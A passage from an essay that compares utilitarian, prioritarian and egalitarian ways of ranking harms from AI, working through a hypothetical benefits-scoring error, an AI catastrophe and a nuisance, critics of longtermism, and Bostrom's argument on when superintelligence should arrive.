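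Prior disadvantage is the easiest of the claims to include in a sum. If the claimants' losses count more than 1.125 times as much as anyone else's, A moves ahead of C, and at just over 1.25 it also moves ahead of B. But giving extra weight to people with low welfare would miss part of what the critics mean. The patients in the hospital study had health insurance, and many were presumably not poor. Silva and Oduro's complaint is about race. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity as a whole. In their view, the definition of AI safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. Only three of the 254 papers in their sample that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. An analyst could give extra weight to harms that continue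 a history of injustice, but someone equally badly off for another reason might object.

The size of each victim's loss is harder to deal with. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, discusses an extreme example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI extinction. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get an eyelash in the eye. Adding up the discomfort makes the eyelashes the worse outcome, and Torres thinks this shows how alienated such reasoning is.

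An analyst can give large losses more weight by squaring each person's loss before adding. A then scores 400,000 and C about 2,000, so the claimants come well ahead of the people suffering a nuisance. But everyone in a catastrophe also loses a great deal. If the analyst squares each person's loss in the final outcome, B scores 2.5 million and is further ahead than before. If the analyst squares each person's expected loss instead, B scores only about 2,500. Concern for people who lose a lot therefore puts A above C, but it puts A above B only if one measures each person's loss by its expected size. With any such formula, enough eyelashes would still outweigh the torture. Someone who thinks no number of eyelashes could outweigh it is rejecting aggregation itself, at least for losses that small.

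### Wrongs, rights and domination

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a Dutch parliamentary committee's report on the benefits scandal, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. That finding did not depend on how much money each parent lost. An official who labels an innocent mother a fraud because she is foreign wrongs her even if she gets the money back within a week.

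AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, bases its objection to longtermism partly on this idea. In the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that expected value calculations look neutral but give more weight to whatever is easy to count. Extinction can enter the calculation as trillions of lost lives, but dignity has no obvious unit. They hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

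An analyst might respond by adding extra units of harm for each wrong. If a false accusation counts as five units on top of the ten each claimant loses, A's total becomes 60,000, and A moves into first place. But enough small harms can still outweigh the wrongs. If C affected 1.4 million people instead of a million, its total would be 63,000, and sparing them a nuisance would again take priority over preventing the accusations. By the same arithmetic, an official should falsely accuse one innocent person if that prevented two other false accusations. Most people who believe in rights think the official must not do this, and a weighted sum cannot rule it out even when it counts violating a right as bad.

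Rights also affect whether Harm A belongs in the ranking at all. The example treats all three harms as misfortunes to be relieved from a limited budget. But if the government's own office runs the faulty system, the government has a duty to stop harming the claimants, regardless of how it ranks requests for help. Switching the system off might cost very little. Only the more expensive measures, such as compensation and a working replacement, would have to compete with B and C for money.

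Some of the worst alleged wrongs involve no malfunction. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, The Nation's response to Coxon and Hubinger, points to AI that obeys its users. It cites the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza, and other software to detect when they had gone home to their families. The military disputed his account of the system. If he is right, research on keeping AI under human control would not have helped, because the system was under control. A total of expected harm would include the deaths, but it would not identify the people who gave the orders, whom The Nation wants punished.

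Philosophers in the republican tradition, notably Philip Pettit, describe another wrong, domination, that can occur without any loss of welfare. Domination means living under a power that someone else can use as they please, without having to answer to you. If claimants cannot question or appeal the score that decides their benefits, the office dominates all 4,000 of them, even in a year when it makes no mistakes and the expected harm is close to zero.

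Many of the critics worry about power in this sense. Müller and Spielkamp want attention paid to the imbalance of power between corporations, governments and the communities they affect. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, co-organized a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 that put safety researchers in conversation with researchers on fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). He concluded, according to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, that setting goals such as "safety" requires both deep technical work and an understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power relations.

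Considering who holds power can change which remedy looks best. A more accurate scoring model reduces the expected harm to claimants but leaves them just as dependent on the office. A right of appeal gives them some control, even if the number of initial errors stays the same. An analyst could count being dominated as a harm to welfare, but would first have to find out who holds power over whom, which an estimate of probable losses doesn't include.

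Concerns about rights and domination can also support the case for prioritizing future harms. Coxon accuses companies of wronging people by gambling with their lives without their consent. A permanent dictatorship sustained by AI would be domination on the largest possible scale.

### Evidence, consent and profit

Total expected harm is already weighted by probability, so a critic who gives Harm A extra priority because it is certain is counting that certainty twice, unless they have a further reason.

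Müller and Spielkamp point out that expected-value theory ideally works with observed frequencies, as with repeated coin flips, whereas probabilities for highly capable AI come from asking experts about something that has never happened. An analyst who shares this worry could reduce poorly supported estimates, and B's lead is so narrow that a modest reduction would put A ahead. But thin evidence can make an estimate too low as easily as too high. The better argument for a reduction is probably that money spent on a known fault is more likely to achieve something, and that likelihood belongs in the estimate of how much harm each project would avert.

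Giving priority to documented harm can itself be unfair. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) note that little research exists on AI's effects in different cultures. They cite work by Hagerty and Rubinov, who found the risk of discriminatory outcomes particularly high outside the United States and Western Europe. The Dutch parents eventually had the support of journalists, courts and a parliamentary inquiry. A rule that put documented cases first would favor victims with such support and could pass over people who were worse off.

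Müller and Spielkamp also suggest that present harms could contribute to a catastrophe. Human rights violations might erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They acknowledge that research would be needed to establish how much these indirect effects matter and whether forecasters neglect them. A plain sum of expected harm can include them without special weights. In the example, preventing A would match preventing B if it also lowered the chance of B by about 1 in 5,000. That is a fifth of B's probability, which is a lot to attribute to one benefits office, though perhaps less implausible for a general practice of governing by unaccountable software.

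Harm A may save the government money. A calculation that subtracts gains from losses counts that saving against the damage, even though the claimants did not consent to the harm and receive none of the money. Jecker and colleagues, who also worry about who gains from AI, see a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss, because it does not threaten near-term profits.

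An analyst could refuse to subtract other people's gains from the losses, or could give more weight to losses that people neither chose nor were compensated for. Either change would answer most of the objection, but neither would favor preventing A over preventing B. Nobody in the hypothetical society chose the catastrophe either, and most people there would earn nothing from the technology behind it. The one difference between the two cases favors preventing B, since a government can later compensate the claimants in A but not the people killed in B.

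### Who does the ranking

Critics also object to the people who assign the numbers. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who were researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied existential risk, made this objection in *Democratising Risk*. They describe the field's most influential outlook as a combination of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that it is valuable for humans to become something more advanced. Under the original definition of existential risk, a just and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and another of 760 transhumanists, 90% of whom were men.

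Cremer and Kemp argue that, when nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one small group's theory decide matters that affect everyone. They do not claim that being unusual makes a theory false. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, replies that longtermism does not depend on transhumanism or total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral outlooks support caring about the future, but doubt that these outlooks would all lead to the same priorities. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation supports this doubt, because its largest figures depend on counting digital minds and settlers of other planets.

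Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, make a harsher accusation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say that racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement, and that it builds systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power while using the language of safety to escape accountability. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres applies this to people who fear AGI as well as those who want it quickly, arguing that both groups imagine the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill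 everyone.

The history of an idea cannot show whether it is true. A person with no connection to eugenics could start with the same probabilities and reach the same total. The accusation is also about who suffers from existing systems and who avoids responsibility for them. Those parts do not depend on that history, and cases like the Dutch scandal are better evidence for them.

No system of weights can account for a complaint about who does the ranking, because the complaint is not about a feature of any harm. The total for A is 40,000 whoever adds it up. But the complaint can reduce confidence in the inputs. Many of the important ones are personal judgments, such as the assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes, and people with similar backgrounds may make similar mistakes. Jecker and colleagues report that a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found none from Africa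 or South America. Guidance written elsewhere could easily miss how a system would work on those continents.

But wider participation would not necessarily help the claimants. If everyone in the hypothetical society voted for their own prospects, B would defeat A by 250 to 1, and so would the nuisance. Real voters may not share the critics' priorities either. The Nation cites the data scientist David Shor's figure that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. So representation for the people at risk has to mean more than a majority vote. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short companion to the paper by Jecker and colleagues, calls for working with people left behind and raising the voices of communities that experience the harms directly. To be protected this way, a minority of 4,000 in a society of a million would probably need some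 rights that the majority could not vote away.

### Small choices that add up to neglect

A ranking can also neglect a group through a long series of choices that each look harmless. Suppose Harms A and C arrive in ten yearly installments. Each year the budget can prevent either a benefits error that would permanently take one unit from every claimant, or a nuisance that would permanently take 0.0045 units from each of the million. The total losses would be 4,000 and 4,500, so an official who ranks by total prevents the nuisance every year, and no one loses much in any single year. After ten years, the official has let the claimants fall from 20 units to 10 to spare everyone else a loss of 0.045.

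People who rank by totals but promise to make an exception whenever someone would suffer serious harm have a problem here, because they might never find a year in which the exception applied. A consistent utilitarian has no new difficulty, because the plain sum gives the same answer for the whole series as for each year.

Hupfer uses an argument of this kind in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* against longtermists, who typically say that work on the far future cannot cause serious harm in the short term. She asks the reader to imagine a law that does not mention a minority, Group X, but gradually diverts resources that would have gone to it to a neighboring, perhaps richer group. Ten years later Group X is much worse off, and she thinks it would be reasonable to say that the law seriously harmed it. Similarly, donors who repeatedly favored the far future could end up abandoning people in low-income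 countries, without intending to and without taking anything from them. Hupfer set out the full argument in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2025.

How well the analogy works depends on what the neglected group was owed. A government that stops protecting claimants from its own errors fails in a duty to them. If a private donor switches from bednets to AI research, many people would say the donor has withdrawn a gift, which is sad for those who lose it but does not wrong them. Others believe that rich people owe the global poor this money as a matter of justice, and for them Group X is a fair comparison.

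Hupfer argues that longtermists cannot solve the problem by forbidding serious harm to people alive now. If the ban is absolute, repeatedly favoring the future becomes wrong, and longtermism collapses. If sufficiently high stakes can override the ban, then tens of trillions of possible future lives will always override it. The argument against an overridable ban depends on the future population being that large. On the low population projection that Thorstad cites, a ban that only enormous stakes could override would usually hold.

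The essay *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking* replies that any priority takes resources from something else, so someone devoted to present poverty could justify harming future people in the same way. Longtermists can also reverse the argument, since governments keep postponing the protection of future generations, who have no vote. Jecker and colleagues quote Toby Ord, who calls it parochial to privilege the small minority of people now alive over the majority yet to be born. They answer that extinction does not wrong people who never exist, but this answer does not apply to people who would be born into a permanent dictatorship.

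Longtermists might also expect diminishing returns on AI safety work to shift their priorities before the neglect became severe. But even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, those returns would have to fall by a factor of 4,000 before bednets did as much good per dollar, so a donor who trusted that estimate could pass over the same people for a very long time.

### What to fix first

Defenders of totals also reply that a list of injustices does not show which to fix first. The Chicago Crusader's list includes Michael Williams, a 65-year-old who spent nearly a year in jail based on an alert from gunshot-detection software. It also includes lenders using AI that, according to the news site The Markup, denied Black applicants 80% more often than comparable white ones, as well as the hospital software and the tenant-screening scores that penalized people with housing vouchers. Most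 of the six claims apply to all of these. Someone with enough money or staff to tackle only one would have to ask how many people each system hurts, how badly, and how much a remedy would achieve. This would mean adding up harms again, though only among the disadvantaged.

The newspaper avoids the choice by calling for legislation, including an AI Civil Rights Act, which could cover many systems at once. This is sensible, since a legal ban on biased scoring doesn't use up a research budget and need not delay work on catastrophes. But regulators still have to decide which companies to investigate, and legislators have limited time.

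Some critics accept comparison. Müller and Spielkamp want assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights to compare risks systematically, include input from many kinds of people, and state the limits of their methods. Jecker and colleagues say that anyone who takes existential risk seriously must consider the ways that large risks compare, combine and rank. Both groups want fairness to disadvantaged people to affect the result, but neither specifies how much more a loss should count when it falls on someone already badly off.

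## Prioritarian ranking: extra weight for people who are worse off

Prioritarians specify how much more a loss should count when it falls on someone badly off. They apply a formula to each person's welfare that gives each additional unit slightly less weight than the one before, then add up the results. The loss of one unit therefore lowers the sum more when the person has very little welfare than when they have plenty.

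The extra weight applies even when two people would gain equally from the same help. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a hundred-dollar bill that could go to a poor person or to a rich person who is out of cash and needs a taxi home, so that both would benefit equally. A utilitarian has no preference, while a prioritarian would give the money to the poor person, who is worse off overall.

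In a prioritarian ranking, the weight on a person's loss depends only on that person's own welfare. A poor person's loss would count just as much if everyone else were equally poor, so prioritarians don't have to think inequality is bad in itself.

### The formula

Let $w_i$ be the welfare of person $i$. A prioritarian wants the following sum to be as large as possible:

$$W=\sum_i g(w_i),\qquad g(w)=\frac{w^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}.$$

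The number γ (gamma) sets how much priority worse-off people get. A small loss to someone at welfare $w$ counts in proportion to $w^{-\gamma}$. If γ is 0, every unit of welfare counts the same and the ranking is utilitarian. If γ is 1, the formula for the value of welfare would divide by zero, so the logarithm of $w$ replaces it.

Claimants have a welfare of 20 and everyone else has 50, so a small loss to a claimant counts 2.5^γ times as much as the same loss to anyone else. That is about 1.6 times if γ is 0.5, 2.5 if it is 1, and 6.25 if it is 2. To choose γ, one can ask how many units of welfare a person at 50 should give up to spare a claimant the loss of one. People will answer differently, and the theory gives no way to decide which answer is right.

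If γ is 0.5, $g$ is twice the square root of welfare. The factor of two doesn't change the ranking, so we can drop it and use $g(w)=\sqrt{w}$. Under Harm A, each claimant's $g(w)$ falls from √20 to √10, or from 4.47 to 3.16. Over 4,000 claimants, this lowers the sum by 5,239. Under Harm C, $g(w)$ falls from √50 to √49.955 for each of a million people, which lowers the sum by 3,183. Harm A now ranks well above Harm C, although its total loss of welfare is smaller.

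Harm B's score depends on when one applies the formula. An ex ante prioritarian takes the square root of each person's expected welfare. The risk of catastrophe lowers expected welfare from 50 to 49.95 for the million and from 20 to 19.98 for the claimants, so B scores 3,545. An ex post prioritarian takes the square root of each person's welfare in each possible outcome, then averages over outcomes. The catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of eliminating everyone's combined score of about 7,089,000, so B scores 7,089.

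A is therefore the worst harm ex ante and B is the worst ex post, even though both rankings use the same facts, probability and degree of concern for the badly off.

The next table gives the scores of B and C for several values of γ, with A's score set to 100 in each row.

| γ | B, ex ante | B, ex post | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 | 113 |
| 0.15 | 104 | 123 | 94 |
| 0.2 | 98 | 122 | 88 |
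| 0.5 | 68 | 135 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 411 | 37 |

Ex ante, A overtakes B at a γ of about 0.18. This is a mild degree of priority, since a small loss to a claimant counts less than 1.2 times as much as a small loss to anyone else. It is enough to put A ahead because the weight rises as the claimants fall from 20 to 10, and averages 1.25 over the whole drop. Ex post, B stays ahead of A by at least 22% at every γ below 1. Raising γ gives more weight to the claimants' losses, but also to falling all the way to zero, as everyone would in the catastrophe. Each unit of a fall to zero counts on average $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as much as a unit of a small loss from the same starting point, which is twice as much if γ is 0.5 and ten times as much if it is 0.9.

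The ranking still depends on B's probability. With γ at 0.5, an ex post prioritarian would rank A first if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 in 1,350, and an ex ante prioritarian would rank B first if it were above about 1 in 680. No one can honestly claim to know the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so choosing between the two versions does not settle the ranking.

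### Where to put death on the scale

As γ approaches 1, the ex post score for B grows without limit, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An ex post prioritarian with a γ of 1 or more would have to accept something hardly anyone believes, that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single death is worse than any number of people losing half their welfare for certain.

Assigning death a welfare slightly above zero would avoid infinity, but B's score then depends heavily on the exact figure. With γ at 1, B scores 3,924 if death has a welfare of 1, and 8,548 if it has a welfare of 0.01. A scores 2,773 in both cases. B's plain total rises only from 49,076 to 50,070.

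To rank harms, a prioritarian needs to know where zero welfare lies as well as how large each loss is. Adding ten units to everyone's welfare in every outcome could therefore change the prioritarian ranking, but not the utilitarian one, which depends only on the size of the losses. Surveys of life satisfaction do not obviously show where zero is, so an official making a prioritarian ranking of real harms would have to choose it. In this example, the choice affects the ex ante version much less because nobody's expected welfare is close to zero.

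### Prospects or outcomes

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, worked out what both versions imply for policies that save lives. In their model, each person has some wealth and some probability of surviving the period. They compared the value of slightly raising one person's chance of survival under prioritarianism with its value under utilitarianism and ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

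Cost-benefit analysis puts a higher value on reducing a richer person's risk of death, because richer people will pay more for safety. Agencies usually hide this by using one average figure for everybody, as Shulman and Thornley did in their calculation for the United States. A utilitarian also puts a higher value on saving the richer person, who has a better life to lose. Under prioritarianism, wealth has two opposing effects. The richer person gains more from surviving but has less priority.

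Suppose a person has welfare $w$ if they survive, with probability $q$, and zero if they die. With the power formula, a small increase in $q$ is worth

$$q^{-\gamma}\,w^{1-\gamma}\ \text{ ex ante,}\qquad \frac{w^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ ex post.}$$

With γ at 0.5 and equal chances of survival, either kind of prioritarian values saving one of the million 1.58 times as much as saving a claimant, while a utilitarian values it 2.5 times as much. An ex ante prioritarian values both lives equally if γ is 1 and favors the claimant if it is higher. An ex post prioritarian can never favor the claimant, whatever the formula, because everyone who dies ends up at the same level and the better-off person falls further to get there. So ex post prioritarianism, though meant to help the badly off, does not give them priority when their lives are at stake. Adler and colleagues found special assumptions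 under which ex post prioritarians value all such risk reductions equally, for instance if $g$ is the logarithm and the dead keep a fixed fraction of their welfare through what they leave to their heirs.

The two versions also differ over people who are already in great danger. If two people would each have a welfare of 50 if they lived, but one has a 10% chance of surviving and the other a 90% chance, their expected welfare is 5 and 45. With γ at 0.5, an ex ante prioritarian gives an extra percentage point of survival three times as much weight for the first person. An ex post prioritarian gives it the same weight for both, because each gains the same chance of living at the same level of welfare. The ex ante version therefore fits the common wish to rescue identified victims, and the concern of environmental justice campaigners for communities that already face many hazards.

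The main objection to the ex ante version is that it ignores how badly off people will actually end up. It gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin for everyone the same score as a certain loss of a thousandth of everyone's welfare. It can also rank an option higher even though its outcome is sure to be worse by prioritarian standards. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two people with a welfare of 100 and the other with nothing, while the alternative certainly gives one person 64 and the other 16. Each person expects 50 from the toss, so its ex ante score is 2 × √50, or 14.1, against √64 + √16, or 12, for the alternative. But whichever way the coin lands, the square roots of the final welfare levels will add up to only 10, which is less than the alternative's 12. Ex ante prioritarians can reply that the toss gives both people an equal chance, which some people think is worth having.

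The ex post version has the opposite fault. Adler and colleagues note that it can violate the Pareto principle under uncertainty by rejecting an option that gives everyone better prospects. Suppose each of the million could give up 0.08 units of welfare for complete protection from B. Each person's expected loss from B is only 0.05, so each does better on average without the protection. An ex post prioritarian with γ at 0.5 would still make them take it, and would do so for any sacrifice up to about 0.1, although nobody's sacrifice benefits anybody else. People's dislike of risk doesn't justify this, because if welfare already reflects how they feel about gambles, the 0.05 already includes that dislike.

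Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve have independent reasons for rejecting the Pareto principle in such cases, but their argument is about risks that leave some people much worse off than others, whereas in B either everyone suffers or nobody does. A related egalitarian measure, the expected equally-distributed equivalent, avoids the problem when people are equally well off and share the same outcome.

Like a plain total, neither version distinguishes a catastrophe from scattered misfortunes. Neither of B's two scores would change if the risk struck each person separately. Capturing a special aversion to disasters requires applying a second formula to each outcome's sum before averaging.

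Adler and colleagues give an example with three people, each with a welfare of 10 if they live and 5 if they die. For simplicity, they add up welfare without priority weights and then take the logarithm of the total. There is a 25% chance of an event that would kill Joe. If Jane and Sally would die in it too, saving Joe raises the total in that event from 15 to 20 and is worth 0.072. If they would survive it, saving Joe raises the total from 25 to 30 and is worth 0.046. However, when people's risks are independent, a formula of this kind gives less value to helping people who are already in greater danger.

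### Future people

Greaves and MacAskill claim that the case for strong longtermism still holds under ex post prioritarianism instead of utilitarianism. They argue by analogy with risk aversion. A risk-averse person cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes, and the work Greaves and MacAskill recommend is meant to avert catastrophes.

Their claim is arithmetically correct if one counts the lives of people who do not yet exist. The formula gives less weight to extra welfare within a life, but not to extra lives. If a hundred trillion future people would each have a welfare of 50, the sum contains a hundred trillion equal terms whatever γ is. The utilitarian calculation is driven by the enormous number of people, and that number is the same in the prioritarian sum.

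One objection is that future people will probably be richer than we are, so a prioritarian should care less about them than about a child at risk of malaria today. This is a good objection to making a prosperous future slightly more prosperous. Suppose the people who benefit from AI work would be ten times as well off as those whom bednets protect. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI spending does 4,000 times as much good as bednets, so a γ of about 3.6 would be needed to cancel the advantage. Few people would give that much priority to the worse off. But if we accept Thorstad's correction for a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the advantage shrinks to 1.6 times, and a γ of about 0.2 is enough to cancel it.

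The objection is much weaker against preventing extinction, because whole lives are at stake. A life with a welfare of 200 adds 14.1 to the sum of square roots, and a life at 20 adds 4.5. The better life therefore counts about three times as much as the worse one, although it has ten times the welfare. Greaves and MacAskill counted each future life as equal to one saved now, so they did not rely on future lives being better. If the danger is a permanent dictatorship, the people living under it would be badly off, so a prioritarian would give them extra weight.

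A more serious doubt is whether prioritarians should count unborn people at all. Someone who is never born is not badly off, and concern for the badly off gives no reason to create happy people. To treat extinction as a loss of future lives, a prioritarian has to assume, as total utilitarians do, that adding happy lives makes the world better.

The claim covers only the ex post version. It would be hard to extend to the ex ante version, which requires knowing each person's prospects. Who will exist in a thousand years depends on what people do now, and there is no agreed way to state the prospects of someone who will probably never exist.

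### Bostrom's argument for earlier superintelligence

In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, should arrive if only people now alive matter. He leaves out the vast future populations that featured in his earlier writing. He argues that prioritarian weighting favors an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from the risk and more to gain.

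Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and an average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

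$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%. With a more modest gain of 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures assume that the only choice is to launch now or never.

If safety research makes launching AGI less dangerous over time, waiting may be better, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's models of this tradeoff, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The best delay is longer if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system.

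The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. A 30-year-old with a 98% chance of living another ten years has an 80% chance of reaching the new era if the launch is immediate and an 88% chance if it is delayed. For an 85-year-old with a 25% chance of living another ten years, the delay lowers the chance from 80% to about 23%.

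Poverty has a similar effect. If success would raise everyone in the hypothetical society to 100 and failure would kill them, a claimant's expected welfare would rise as long as the chance of failure was below 80%, compared with 50% for everyone else. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, and so less reason to wait, because their lower life expectancy outweighs the youth of their populations.

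Giving extra weight to the interests of the old, sick and poor should then make the best launch date earlier. But this depends on judging how badly off people are before the gamble, as an ex ante prioritarian does. An ex post prioritarian judges how badly off they are afterward. Suppose half the population has a welfare of 20 and half has 50, and the gamble again leads to 100 or to death. A utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 65%. With γ at 0.5, an ex ante prioritarian would accept slightly more, up to 67%. An ex post prioritarian would accept only 42%, because people who die in a failed launch are worse off than anyone was before it, so preventing their deaths gets the most weight. Bostrom's claim that priority for the worse off shortens timelines is therefore much less general than it sounds, since an ex post prioritarian would want more safety before launch than a utilitarian would.

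### Four measures of who is worse off

The argument also depends on how length of life affects whether someone counts as badly off. Bostrom considers four measures.

| Who counts as worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best date |
|---|---|---|
| People with few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| People who have lived few years so far | The young | Pulls it later |
| People whose whole lives will be short | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
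| People who die before about 70 (the "full cup") | The young | Significantly later |

Bostrom rejects the measure based on years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. If total lifespan matters instead, their claims are equal.

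Applying the total-years measure to a whole population requires a forecast. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps improving, children there can expect longer lives than people who are now middle-aged, so the young get less weight. People aged around 80 have the shortest expected totals, while a centenarian has already lived longer than most newborns can expect to. High infant mortality complicates this in poor countries, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know the result. If medicine were likely to extend life dramatically within a few decades even without AGI, anyone due to die before then would be especially unfortunate, which would favor launching AGI earlier.

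On the "full cup" measure, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. This makes success less valuable, since much of its benefit was centuries of extra life. It also makes failure worse for the young, who might otherwise have reached 70, than for the old, who have already lived about that long. The young then get more weight and have a stronger interest in waiting.

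Bostrom thinks this measure confuses old age with the problems that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. He sees no reason why people's years should stop being valuable at 70 if superintelligence restored their youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

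This is a good argument that later years can be worth having, but it does not show that a 75-year-old's extra century should take priority over a child's first 70 years. A person can value both and still want to secure the child's years first. Bostrom's reply to the full cup also doesn't refute "fair innings", a related view he mentions from medical ethics, on which people who would otherwise miss a normal lifespan have a special claim to care.

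The measures also have different effects when applied to final outcomes. By total years, young people in rich countries seem fortunate because most will probably live into their eighties. But if a launch fails, a five-year-old will have lived only five years, fewer than almost anyone else. An ex post prioritarian who cares about total years would give that child's death more weight than an 80-year-old's, and would have a reason to delay the launch.

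### Caveats and replies

Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and more exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He cautions that nobody fully controls when AGI arrives, and that attempts to delay it could backfire by pushing development into secret military programs or by discrediting warnings if no disaster follows. He says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. In an interview with Wired, quoted in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, the interviewer objected that ordinary deaths leave others to carry on, whereas nobody else will ever be born if AI kills everyone. Bostrom replied that he was asking what would be best for people alive today, including people in Bangladesh.

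In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long credited Bostrom as an influence, is not satisfied with these conditions. He calls the restriction to existing people a deniability clause that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. But Bostrom states the restriction openly in his paper's subtitle and abstract. Haggstrom's better point is that existing people care about more than their own well-being. He cares about future generations himself, so leaving them out misrepresents his interests too. Bostrom considers people's concern for relatives and friends, but only for those already alive. He expects old people's love for their grandchildren and young people's love for their grandparents to roughly cancel out.

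Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He is guessing about what people would reject, but his objection is especially relevant to the prioritarian argument, which uses the supposed interests of the poor to justify endangering them. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported the argument in May 2026 under a headline that translates as "Who wants faster AI? The old, sick and poor, says study" (Exame's *Quem quer IA mais rápida?* (2026)). But Bostrom's claim is about what would serve these groups' interests. He warns that their stated preferences may differ, and he has no survey showing that poor people want AI to arrive sooner.

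The poor might not share in the benefits either. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, could gain more than others, but he treats this as outside the paper's scope. Unequal sharing could remove the poor's special reason to hurry. In the gamble between 100 and death, suppose a claimant has only a one-in-four chance of sharing in success and otherwise stays at 20. Success is then worth 40 to the claimant in expectation, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 80% to 50%, the same as for everyone else. If a successful launch left claimants under the permanent control of whoever owned the AI, they could end up worse off than before, and the highest acceptable risk would be lower still.

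The 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model would be the same if a launch were certain to kill 97% of people, picked by lottery, and give the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by that offer, although each person's prospects are the same as in the original gamble, where everyone lives or dies together. Prioritarian weights cannot explain why one might be worse than the other, because both the ex ante and the ex post versions give the two launches equal scores. To rank them differently, one has to care about something else, such as inequality between the survivors and the dead, or whether anyone survives at all.

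## Egalitarian ranking: equal outcomes and equal shares of risk

An egalitarian can explain why a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people is worse than one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Only the first is sure to leave some people dead and others alive. Egalitarians think inequality between people is bad in itself, so they think how bad one person's loss is depends partly on how other people fare. Their rankings therefore depend on whether people suffer misfortunes together, which does not affect the utilitarian total or either prioritarian sum.

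### Outcomes, risks and groups

Someone who wants equality may want people to end up equally well off or to face equal risks beforehand. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, call this a choice between "the equality of prospects or the prospects for equality". In their example, a policymaker can toss a coin to decide whether Janet or John gains 900 units of welfare, or give each of them 400 for certain. The toss offers both people the same prospects, worth 450 each, so anyone concerned only with equal prospects prefers it. But the toss puts one person 900 units ahead of the other, so someone who wants equal outcomes may choose the 400 each, although the total is smaller.

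Adler and Sanchirico conclude that people who care about equality and judge policies only by their effects on well-being should look at outcomes. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) supports this conclusion by arguing that someone who looks only at prospects may have to call a change harmless while knowing that it will turn out badly. His argument also counts against ex ante prioritarianism. His example is a change in climate that will impoverish either the tropics or the far north and south, while enriching the other region so much that nobody's expected welfare falls.

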